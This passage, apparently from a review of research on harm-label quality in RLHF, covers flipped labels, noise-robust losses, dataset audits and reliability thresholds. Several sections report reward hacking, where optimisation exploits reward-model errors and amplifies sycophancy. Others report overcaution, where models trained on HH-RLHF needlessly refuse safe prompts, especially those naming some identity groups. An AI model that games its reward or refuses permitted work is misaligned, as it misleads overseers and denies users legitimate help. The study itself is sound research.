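Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material may give many labellers the same bias, a preference for responses that offer immediate emotional comfort. They have no direct evidence that this has happened in preference labelling, but their calculations would apply to any shared influence.

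Suppose strain affects a fifth of the labels and, in those labels, makes a comforting response 15 percentage points more likely to win. Across the dataset, its chance of winning rises by three points, say from 50% to 53%. This produces a score gap of only 0.12, but training multiplies the comforting response's odds by about 1.27 at a penalty weight of 0.5 and by about 3.3 at a weight of 0.1.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also distinguish a shared lean from correlation between labellers. If 1,000 people work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people. The correlation makes any average less precise, but it doesn't create the three-point shift, which would remain even if every labeller worked alone.

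### How optimisation finds the reward model's mistakes

The calculations so far compare two responses, but a language model can write many more, and training favours those that score highest. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this makes a bad behaviour more common. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs, but the mathematics covers any behaviour. When optimisation is weak, a behaviour becomes more common if responses that show it score higher on average than those that don't. When optimisation is strong, a few very high scores can matter more than the average.

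An invented case shows how. Suppose every safe response scores 0, while 99% of harmful responses score −2 and the other 1% score +4, perhaps because they are long, confident and full of disclaimers. The reward model ranks 99% of harmful responses below the safe ones, so it would do very well on a test with ordinary pairs. Training multiplies the odds of a harmful response by the average of e^(score / λ) over the harmful responses:

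at λ = 1: 0.99 × e^(−2) + 0.01 × e^4 = 0.68

at λ = 0.5: 0.99 × e^(−4) + 0.01 × e^8 = 29.8

Training with the stronger penalty makes harmful responses less common, but halving the penalty weight raises their odds to about 30 times those in the starting model, even with the same labels and reward model.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for biased scores in publicly available reward models. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The researchers then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of responses to choose from, the selected response endorsed the mistake more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher,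 and less often on the rest.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its labels, and the researchers optimised language models against the smaller ones. The true score rose at first and then fell. When they simply picked the best of many responses, it followed the formula

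true gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β, and by twice that distance the formula predicts that all of it has gone.

The large model labelled every pair consistently with its own scores, so mistakes in the labels can't explain the decline. The smaller models learned to approximate those scores imperfectly, even though their labels were correct. Gao and colleagues note that simple random error in the smaller models' scores wouldn't explain the decline either. If half of the variation in scores were random error, only half of any increase in score would be real, but true quality would still keep rising. The decline must have come from errors with some other structure.

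The KL penalty didn't solve the problem in their tests. It worked like stopping training early, and at any given distance from the starting model, the true score was no higher with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly in line with

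√(the smaller of log M and K)

This suggests increasing K only as fast as the logarithm of M. Optimising more than this risks exploiting the reward model's errors, while optimising less misses some of the possible improvement. More data helps only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about 40%.

The pattern held in their experiments even when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser. That is encouraging, but the noise followed the Bradley-Terry model, so it was most likely to flip a label when two responses had nearly the same true score, which is where a wrong label does the least damage. The experiments didn't test errors concentrated in one topic or dialect.

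Training without a reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall when developers trained language models directly on preference pairs. Correcting for response length didn't remove this pattern and may have made it worse.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the training step that raises the score also produces responses that expose the reward model's errors. A developer could collect new labels for those responses and retrain the reward model on them, but if the new labels contained the original mistake, the retrained model would repeat it.

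### Training losses that allow for flipped labels

Developers can also change the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. For an ordinary preference pair, the loss is

L = −ln(predicted probability that the labelled winner is better)

Let L′ be the loss for the same pair with the label reversed. Chowdhury and colleagues compare two ways of using both:

conservative loss = (1 − ε) × L + ε × L′

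unbiased loss = ((1 − ε) × L − ε × L′) / (1 − 2ε)

The conservative loss, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats every label as slightly doubtful. This discourages extreme scores, but it doesn't recover the true preference. In the example with 20% of labels flipped at random, it lowers the safer response's predicted win rate from 74% to 64%, further from the true 90%.

The unbiased loss does recover it. On average, it equals the ordinary loss on labels without flips, and the win rate it fits is

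p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε) = (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.90

This is the same correction used earlier for a classifier's prevalence estimate, with ε as the error rate in both directions. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that training with it takes roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as training on error-free labels to reach the same quality, or about 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

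Both losses assume that every pair has the same flip rate, below 50%. The theory also assumes that the developer knows the rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, trying several values and checking each on data left out of training. If the left-out labels contain the same mistakes, they are a poor guide to the right value.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied how well models trained with ordinary losses perform when nothing corrects for label errors. In their mathematical model, prompts form two clusters with opposite preferred answers, labels flip at random with probability ε, and training stops after a limited number of steps. If the clusters are compact and far apart, the trained model makes very few mistakes on new pairs, as long as ε is below 50% by a margin that shrinks as the dataset grows.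 If the clusters are loose or close together, accuracy falls sooner as ε rises, and the data needed grows at least as fast as 1 / (1 − 2ε)².

This result explains why training can still work when a surprising number of clear-cut cases are mislabelled at random. But harm labels are often hardest to get right on borderline cases, where the theory gives much less reason to expect training to tolerate errors.

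### When the flip rate depends on the item

Correcting labels with a single flip rate can make systematic errors worse. Suppose the developer assumes a rate of 20%, which is correct for most of the data, but 60% of labels in one dialect are flipped. If the safer response should win 90% of comparisons in that dialect, it wins only 42% in the labels. The unbiased loss then fits a win rate of (0.42 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 37%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 42%.

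| Loss | Assumed flip rate | Learned gap where 20% flip | Learned gap where 60% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 1.05 | −0.32 |
| Conservative | 20% for every pair | 0.59 | −0.19 |
| Unbiased | 20% for every pair | 2.20 | −0.55 |
| Adjusted for each pair | The true rate | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Im and Li suggest that their theorem would still apply if each item had its own flip rate, with the average used as the rate. Their argument depends on how many labels are wrong, not on where they are. The average error rate can therefore be low even when the model treats one group of users wrongly every time. If the dialect made up 5% of the data, for example, a reward model that was wrong on every pair in the dialect and right on all others would have an error rate of only 5%.

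Language models recognise dialects and topics easily, so a reward model can learn a separate, mistaken rule for each one whose examples are mislabelled. A reward model that couldn't recognise a dialect might do better, because correct labels from the rest of the data would outweigh the mistakes.

The method in the last row of the table requires an estimated flip rate for each pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, train a small second model to predict this rate from the length of the responses, how predictable their wording is, and how strongly the language model prefers one to the other. If the predicted rate is 50%, the pair has no effect on training. Above 50%, training can reverse the label. With 40% of labels flipped, the method picked the better response 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the conservative loss and 48% for the unbiased one. However,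 the researchers had generated the flips from the same kinds of features that the method uses. Those features might not reveal a flip rate that depends on dialect.

Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, replace the fixed rate with a confidence estimate for each pair, calculated from the language model's internal activity. But they first use PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels to train the part that estimates confidence. If those labels contained a consistent mistake, the method would probably assign high confidence to the wrong answer.

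Another approach is to leave out suspicious labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matches each label with the reward model's predictions for similar texts and drops the labels that fit worst. This makes sense when mistakes are scattered, but in the dialect 58% of the labels favour the more harmful response, so the correct labels look out of place and the method could discard them.

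The same problem affects estimates of how noisy a dataset is. Pan and colleagues used an automatic tool that flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and 39% of those in HH-RLHF as possible errors. A mistake that all the labellers shared would look consistent, so the 1.4% figure doesn't rule one out. The 39% figure may partly reflect what the labels mean rather than errors, since a "rejected" response in HH-RLHF is often safe.

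No loss function can solve this problem using the labels alone. If the safer response wins 42% of comparisons in a dialect, the labellers may actually prefer it 90% of the time but have 60% of their labels flipped, or they may have made no mistakes and slightly prefer the other response. Both explanations predict the same data, so the developer needs carefully checked reference labels from that dialect to tell them apart.

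## What happened when models were trained on flawed harm labels

Scattered labeling mistakes should weaken training and consistent ones should misdirect it, according to the arithmetic of flipped labels. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction, some by corrupting good labels and others by correcting bad ones. A reward model that ranks a few more pairs wrongly won't necessarily produce a chatbot that behaves worse, and most of the experiments don't go on to test whether it does.

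### Random errors in a reward model

In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a general-purpose dataset. Its training set has about 8,700 comparisons, in which people rated one response against another on seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). They then replaced some of these ratings with random ones and trained again. They tested the models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which check whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

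| Ratings replaced | RewardBench average | Safety | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | RM-Bench safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.728 | 0.804 | 0.873 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.885 | 0.930 | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.839 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.878 | 0.894 | 0.636 | 0.619 | 0.826 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.743 | 0.872 | 0.548 | 0.724 | 0.815 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.542 | 0.441 | 0.668 | 0.398 |

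At 25%, the RM-Bench average was about the same as the clean baseline (0.655 versus 0.654), but the RewardBench average was four points lower. Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance at 25% matches the clean baseline, which is true only of the RM-Bench average.

The corruption also reverses fewer ratings than the replacement rates suggest. A rating drawn at random from the seven levels has a three in seven chance of favouring the original winner, a one in seven chance of being a tie, and a three in seven chance of favouring the wrong winner. Replacing a quarter of the ratings therefore reverses about 11% of all ratings, and replacing half reverses about 21%.

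When half the ratings were replaced, safety scores on RewardBench fell by about two points, while reasoning scores fell by more than 18. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that preferences about safety carry a clearer signal. Another possible explanation is that the safety items are easy, since noise does seem to lower scores less on easy items. With three quarters of the ratings replaced, scores fell by seven points on ordinary chat and 18 on Chat Hard. RM-Bench sorts its items by difficulty, and with half the ratings replaced, accuracy rose slightly on the easy ones (from 0.862 to 0.886) and fell on the hard ones (from 0.418 to 0.346).

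Easy items probably explain only part of the result, because chat started with a higher score than safety and still lost more at 50%. The reward model also started from a language model that had already learned to follow instructions and may have been able to tell a refusal from a dangerous answer before it was trained on any of these ratings. If so, a few thousand correct labels might be enough for it to learn to score the right one higher. A breakdown of the safety items by difficulty would help settle this, but the published results don't include one.

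The smaller differences in the table may not mean much. With clean ratings, the method scored 0.873 on RM-Bench safety in this table but 0.907 in the paper's main results, perhaps because the runs differed in length. That gap is as large as the drop from replacing a quarter of the ratings with random ones. Reasoning scores were also higher when all the ratings were random than when half were, which makes no sense as an effect of noisier ratings.

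More fundamentally, both benchmarks test only which of two responses scores higher, not by how much. In the earlier example, flipping 20% of labels halved the gap between two responses' scores without changing their order. A reward model could therefore pass these tests and still push a language model towards safe responses only half as hard as one trained on correct labels. Afsharrad and colleagues didn't train a language model with their reward models, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

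A second test added "systematic shift noise", which moved ratings one level up or down. Even when this was done to every rating, the RewardBench average was 0.846. Each rating was equally likely to move either way, whatever the text was about, and a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses the winner. The result is reassuring about labellers who are imprecise about the strength of a preference, but it doesn't show what happens when labellers get one dialect or topic wrong every time.

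### Better labels for borderline prompts

*Paved with True Intents* tested the opposite change, replacing doubtful labels with more careful ones. Six university students labelled 1,275 of the borderline prompts its classifiers had picked out, usually one student per prompt. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55. The students disagreed with the original labels from WildGuardMix, the source dataset, on 27.5% of prompts. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

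The researchers then trained the same classifier on the same prompts with each set of labels. Its mean F1 on held-out tests was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students' labels. Adding a student-written sentence about what each user wanted raised it to 0.822.

A gain of 0.011 could easily be luck. Elsewhere in the project, the researchers repeated two other training methods on ten versions of the training data, and the F1 scores had standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.013. They give no standard deviation for the relabelling test. The classifier also seems to have been Google's Gemma 3 12B, which scored 0.802 on the project's test sets before any of this training. If so, training on 1,275 prompts with the original labels didn't measurably improve it, and training with the new labels improved it only a little.

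The result may be less discouraging than it seems, because the experiment may have compared labels that were about 20% wrong with labels that were about 13% wrong. An improvement of that size shouldn't be expected to have a large effect. If safe and harmful labels are about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 means that two students agree on 77.5% of prompts. If their mistakes are also independent, each student mislabels about 13% of prompts. For labels of that quality to differ from the originals on 27.5% of prompts, about 20% of the originals would have to be wrong. The assumption of independence is doubtful for prompts that people wrote to be deceptive, but the rough size of the improvement is probably right.

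The test sets would also obscure some of the gain, because they come from different projects with their own definitions of harm and their reference labels contain mistakes too. The result is weak evidence that relabelling helps. It is slightly better evidence that labels with moderate agreement can still be useful, since these labels did at least as well as the ones they replaced despite a kappa of 0.55, which would look poor in a published paper.

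Labels can also be combined in ways other than a majority vote. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) trained three classifiers on HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts. One learned from majority votes, one learned from the proportion of labellers who chose each label, and one had a separate output for each labeller. On posts that divided the labellers, all three matched the majority about 70% of the time and a dissenting labeller about 30% of the time. The classifier trained on proportions did not differ significantly from the one trained on majority votes. The classifier with separate outputs did worst, scoring 0.245 on one group of disputed posts, where the other two classifiers scored about 0.46.

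This suggests that a classifier may learn nothing from disagreement kept in its training data. It doesn't rule out jury learning, which the researchers couldn't test because HateXplain doesn't record who the labellers were. Some groups have less to lose from a majority vote. When Oesterling and colleagues compared each group's inferred rules with the majority's, the groups with the least distinctive rules included women, white people and people with degrees. Those were the largest groups in their categories, so the majority's labels already reflected their views.

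### The detoxification studies of 2021

Neither of those experiments tested how its labels affected a model that writes text. The clearest early evidence on that comes from *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), which tested four methods of detoxification, or making a language model produce less toxic text, on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One method trained the model further on harmless comments. Two others steered its choice of words as it wrote, one with a toxicity classifier and the other with a second language model. The fourth generated ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier scored as least toxic. All four methods depended on the same public dataset of labelled news comments.

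The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One of the steering methods raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English (the paper's term for the comparison dialect), and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Stronger steering widened the gap. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times higher on African-American English than on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting of the other steering method, it was almost 400 times higher. That setting ruins the model's predictions in general, so the figure is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its likely size.

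Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 tweets with those from the original GPT-2. Every method made the text less toxic, but quality fell, and it fell more when the tweet was in African-American English. On those tweets, all the detoxified models tended to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues trace this to two faults in the labelled comments. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English mistake it for abuse, an error that better labellers would avoid. But a lot of real abuse also mentions minorities, so words like "Muslim" appear in toxic comments more often than in harmless ones even if every label is correct.

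Before training, Xu and colleagues removed the comments with low agreement, which were those that between 10% and 50% of labellers called toxic, but the bias remained. A developer who discarded disputed items from this dataset would have very high agreement on the rest and the same problem with dialect. Xu and colleagues didn't train a version of GPT-2 on corrected labels, so their study can't show how much of the damage came from labelling errors.

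*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports a similar effect when a classifier filters the training text. The classifier flagged tweets in African-American English more often, and the model trained on the filtered text lost more of its ability to predict that dialect. But human raters found that the filtering made the model's output less toxic, particularly after prompts in African-American English. Speakers of the dialect may therefore have had both the largest loss and the largest benefit from the filtering, so it is hard to say whether it left them better off.

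TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that in late 2022, the Perspective classifier still wrongly flagged comments that disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Preference data, which replaced toxicity classifiers as the main way of making chatbots harmless, also had a version of this problem.

### The audit of Anthropic's dataset

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, starting with its content. Crowdworkers, who were given no definition of harm, had written prompts to provoke harmful responses and then picked the more harmful of two responses. Some prompts were about violent crimes, while others were about what words someone might spell in alphabet soup or whether time only flows forward.

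The auditors read a random 10% of the responses that had won on harmlessness, about 4,200 in all, and sorted them into three categories:

| Category | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | The model declines for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | The response is harmless because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or printing nonsense |
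| Harmful | 43.7% | The response answers the harmful request or expresses harmful views, and won because the other one was worse |

In one of the harmful cases, a user who claims to be a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man. The preferred response asks whether the user has any homeless friends he could choose instead, while the rejected one suggests accusing the man of a second killing.

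These figures are also somewhat unreliable, because the auditors labelled almost every conversation just once, and on the 400 they labelled twice, kappa was only 0.50. The two rounds gave similar totals (162 and 170 harmful, for example), so the overall shares are probably about right, though many individual labels are disputable. The "acceptable" category is also strict. A crowdworker who preferred a confused response to a dangerous one followed the instructions, and 56% of the winning responses were harmless in the plain sense of the word.

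Next the auditors trained three old models on the data: GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose these because they had no earlier safety training that could confuse the results. They used direct preference optimisation to train each model three times, on the helpfulness comparisons alone, on the full dataset, and on a filtered version that left out every prompt containing any of 50 identity terms. They then tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones.

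Models trained only on helpfulness refused almost nothing, at most 1.4% of either kind of prompt. The others refused far more:

| Model | Safe prompts refused, full dataset | Safe prompts refused, filtered | Unsafe prompts refused, full dataset | Unsafe prompts refused, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
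| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

The harmlessness data made the models safer. On prompts that tend to draw toxic text, the chance that GPT-2 would produce some at least once in 25 attempts fell from 54% to 16%. But the auditors detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and many of the refusals they found were claims not to understand. When asked about the process for terminating a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full dataset apologised and said it didn't understand the question, while the version trained only on helpfulness gave an answer. This is unsurprising given the content analysis, since nearly half of the winning responses were failures and the training rewarded the models for imitating them.

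The models also refused safe prompts about some groups more often than others. The auditors put each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". These differences roughly follow the data, where terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts, and "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness prompts.

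Removing the prompts with identity terms cut the dataset by only about 4% but lowered the refusal rate for almost every term. It also made the models refuse fewer of the unsafe prompts. The auditors stress that they didn't intend the filtered dataset as an improved one.

This is strong evidence that the dataset taught small models to associate some groups with harm. It is weaker evidence that wrong labels were the cause, because no model was trained on the same pairs with corrected labels, and the filter removed good and bad labels alike. As with the news comments, the association could arise even if every label were correct. If nearly all the prompts that mention Muslims are hostile, and the winning responses to them are refusals or failures, a small model may learn to refuse whenever Muslims are mentioned. Counting how often each group appears in harmful and harmless prompts would reveal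 this problem, but an agreement test would not, because the labellers could agree about every pair.

A larger model might distinguish the word from the hostility, but the audit can't show whether one would. The audit does cast doubt on the common excuse that safety requires some loss of helpfulness. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 influential papers that cite the dataset's original publication and found this view in half of them. A chatbot that can't explain how to end a contract is less helpful without being any safer.

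### From labels to reward models to chatbots

The audit's training method skipped the reward model. Two other studies of the same dataset help to fill in that step.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined a small public reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF. The model's rankings matched the crowdworkers' on 57% of the pairs before training and 74% afterwards, so they still differed from 26% of the labels it had been trained on. GPT-4 Turbo's rankings tended to differ from the same labels. They matched the crowdworkers' on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched them both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where it had differed from them both times.

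The hopeful interpretation is that scattered mistakes in the labels had little effect on the reward model, as theory predicts. But the two models might apply a definition of "harmless" that differs from people's, and a model with 435 million parameters may have been too small to learn the harder cases. Revel and colleagues also found signs that the reward model had accidentally learned to respond to tone. When they rewrote responses to sound more positive, it disagreed with the human labels more often.

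Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, trained the same small chatbot with four reward models. They measured each reward model's accuracy on cleaned test data. Three people then compared the chatbot's responses with the winning responses in the dataset.

| Reward model | Accuracy on harmlessness pairs | People preferred the chatbot | People preferred the dataset's response |
|---|---|---|---|
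| Beaver-7B | 61.8% | 51% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.5% | 58% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73.6% | 80% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 75.8% | 80% | 2% |

More accurate reward models produced better chatbots. But the comparison used a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and the four reward models differ in much more than label quality. Beating the dataset's own responses is also weak evidence of quality, given what the audit found in them. The chatbot trained with Beaver-7B had the highest reward during training and the worst results afterwards. Different reward models score on different scales, so a rising reward doesn't show whether the labels behind it were any good.

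Liu and colleagues also tested whether cleaning the training data made models more harmless. They had GPT-4 judge each pair four times and reversed the label if it consistently preferred the other response, which changed 20,938 of about 76,000 training pairs. They also dropped pairs that were toxic, too close to call, or defective. They then used direct preference optimisation to train Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B on both the original and cleaned versions, and had another reward model, Starling-34B, score the results for harmlessness. With the cleaned data, Pythia's score improved from −10.3 to −9.5 and LLaMA's from −9.7 to −8.9.

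The improvement is real on that judge's scale, but it is weak evidence about harm labels in particular, because the training pairs seem to have been mostly about helpfulness. GPT-4 set aside 0.8% of them as toxic, the same share as in one of the helpfulness test sets. In the harmlessness test set, the share was 39%, close to the 43.7% of winners that Chehbouni and colleagues judged harmful. GPT-4 was also told to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, so for any harmlessness pairs, the cleaning changed the labeling criterion as well as the labels. And the Starling models learned from AI feedback, so the judge may favor the same responses as GPT-4.

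### Needless refusals and missed harms

Bad labels can make a system too strict, too lenient, or both at once, and a single score can hide which. *Paved with True Intents* examined the errors of its own classifier, which was fine-tuned on the students' labels. On the WildGuard test set, 69% of the classifier's 205 errors were harmful prompts that it had passed as safe, often because a fictional cover story disguised the request. On ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations, its 252 errors were split more evenly between missed harmful prompts and false alarms. Many of these errors were innocent questions flagged because they contained alarming words.

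The same classifier therefore needed to be stricter about stories and more relaxed about vocabulary, so moving its threshold in either direction would have fixed one problem and worsened the other. The project instead gave it more information. In one comparison, two classifiers had to state what the user wanted before choosing a label. The researchers rewarded the first only for the correct label, and the second also for a statement that matched the one a student had written. The first classifier's F1 averaged 0.818 over five test sets, and the second's averaged 0.836.

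Most of that gain came from the sets where false alarms are a known problem. F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958 on XSTest and from 0.685 to 0.743 on ToxicChat, but fell slightly on two of the other three sets. Both classifiers were trained on the same harm labels, so the comparison doesn't test label accuracy. It suggests that even a correct yes/no label leaves out useful information. For example, a "safe" label on a prompt about "killing" a process doesn't include the reason the prompt is safe.

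A classifier's false alarm leads to a needless refusal only if a developer uses the classifier to block prompts or trains a chatbot on its labels, and the project did neither. The HH-RLHF audit remains the more direct evidence about chatbots. In that audit, GPT-2 trained on the full dataset both refused a third of the safe prompts and failed to refuse 39% of the unsafe ones.

### The experiment that is missing

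*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest anyone has come to testing how changes in labelling affect the finished models. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to prompts on gender-related subjects. They rated each response for toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the same ratings.

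One experiment varied who rated the responses while keeping the number of ratings equal. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's. Agreement on toxicity was low within every group compared, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.33 to 0.44. Alpha was 0.38 for both men and women, so an agreement test could not have distinguished their labels, even though the two sets produced different models.

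In other experiments, the researchers changed how they processed the ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote did, so if a majority vote had cut toxicity by 10 points, keeping every rating would have cut it by about 15. Using the five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than using a yes/no version.

Each response had about three ratings, so keeping them all preserved the disagreement that a vote throws away, but it also gave the models about three times as many labels to learn from. Either difference may explain the better results. The yes/no version was also smaller because it left out neutral ratings. Repeating the majority experiment with three times as many responses would show how much of the 53% is due to the amount of data. The fine-tuning experiments have another limitation. A model can become less toxic by saying less, and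 they measured toxicity and emotional awareness but not needless refusals.

This approach relies on the effect of label quality on the finished chatbot, which is the least tested step. None of these studies changes only the codebook, or only how well labellers agree, and then measures the effect on a chatbot of the size that companies release. Afsharrad and colleagues controlled the errors but measured their effect only as far as the reward model. Chehbouni and colleagues tested a finished model, but it was GPT-2, which is far smaller than those chatbots.

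The missing experiment is simple. Two teams of labellers would judge the same 50,000 pairs of responses, one team using a vague codebook and the other a detailed one. The researchers would report alpha for both teams, train the same large model several times on each set of labels, and count toxic answers, needless refusals and missed harms separately for each dialect and group. At a dollar or more per human judgment, the labels would cost at least $100,000, which is a lot for a university but very little for a leading AI company. A company that has revised its own codebook and retrained its models may already have much of the data.

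## Deciding how much reliability is enough

No experiment has yet shown how reliable harm labels must be to produce a safe chatbot, so developers have to borrow their standards from content analysis. Lacy and colleagues report that Krippendorff advises relying on labels with an alpha above 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from labels between 0.667 and 0.80. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) takes the same thresholds from the latest edition of his textbook and calls anything below 0.667 poor agreement. Lacy and colleagues themselves want coefficients above 0.8 unless the research is truly exploratory, and would drop any variable below 0.7.

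### Where the cut-offs come from

The 0.80 threshold goes back to Krippendorff's 1980 remark that correlations between two labelled variables tend to be insignificant when the labels' reliability is below 0.8. That is a reason for caution in a study of newspapers, but it has little to do with training a model. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff first described the lower threshold in "highly tentative and cautious" terms and later treated 0.8 as the minimum for any serious purpose. Lacy and colleagues call all such thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and say there is no definitive answer to how much reliability is enough.

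Other fields accept lower agreement. Many medical researchers accept a kappa above 0.4, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says values above 0.6 are generally considered acceptable. WildGuard's labels for harmful responses have a kappa of 0.50, which would be high enough for many medical researchers but too low for content analysis.

Alpha depends on prevalence, so the same cut-off is also much stricter when harm is rare. If labellers make independent mistakes, an alpha of 0.80 means each mislabels about 5% of responses when half are harmful, but just over 1% when only 5% are harmful.

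### The case for discarding unreliable labels

The strict view is that labels below the reliability threshold shouldn't be used at all. Appen's *Krippendorff's alpha*, a guide from a company that sells labelled data, applies Krippendorff's levels to AI. It recommends training only on labels with an alpha of at least 0.80, and rewriting the guidelines and relabelling if alpha is below 0.667.

One argument for this is that low agreement means either that some labellers are mistaken or that the codebook doesn't suit the material, and more training data won't fix a bad codebook. Lacy and colleagues add that a difficult task doesn't justify a lower standard. They have often exceeded 0.80 when labelling whether a news story leans for or against someone, which also takes judgment.

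In *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning*, Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023) tested the standard in 63,000 simulations, each with five labellers and 1,000 documents, a fifth of which belonged to the category of interest. They concluded that an alpha of at least 0.8 is desirable for satisfying predictions, but didn't define "satisfying", so the figure is partly a judgment about how much accuracy to give up. A developer with 100,000 labels also has more chance to average out random mistakes than a simulated team with 1,000 documents.

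### The case for training on them anyway

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, argue that the 0.8 rule is irrelevant to training. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items. They tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted labels, as a real developer would have to, and the correct ones.

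When the labeling mistakes were random, they had little effect on what the network learned, even at a very low kappa. The network was more accurate than its score on the ordinary test indicated, because it was often right where the test labels were wrong.

When the simulated labeller overused one of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too. At low values of kappa, the network looked more accurate than it was, because the test labels contained the same mistake. This began at a kappa of about 0.55 when the items' features were very strong clues to the correct label. With moderate or strong clues, it happened at levels that researchers usually tolerate, and with weak clues it could happen even above 0.8.

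Reidsma and Carletta conclude that the pattern of disagreement matters more than the reliability coefficient. Their simulation used only one feature and five roughly equally common labels, but the arithmetic of flipped preference labels leads to the same conclusion.

Artstein and Poesio accept that agreement coefficients are poor predictors of how well a model will learn. They object that a model can learn a meaningless pattern, and that agreement is the basic evidence that labels capture something real. This objection is especially strong for harm labels. Reidsma and Carletta knew that correct labels existed beneath the noise because they had created those labels themselves. A developer with an alpha of 0.20 may have labels that weakly track harmfulness or labels that weakly track rudeness, and a model could learn either one.

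To find patterns in disagreement, Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether two labellers' choices are related on the items where they disagree. This can't work for a yes/no label, because if one labeller said "harmful" on a disputed item, the other must have said "safe". For harm labels, it is better to count how many disagreements go in each direction and check whether they cluster in a topic or dialect. If labellers A and B disagree on 60 responses and A is stricter on 55 of them, the disagreement isn't random.

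### How many labellers to pool

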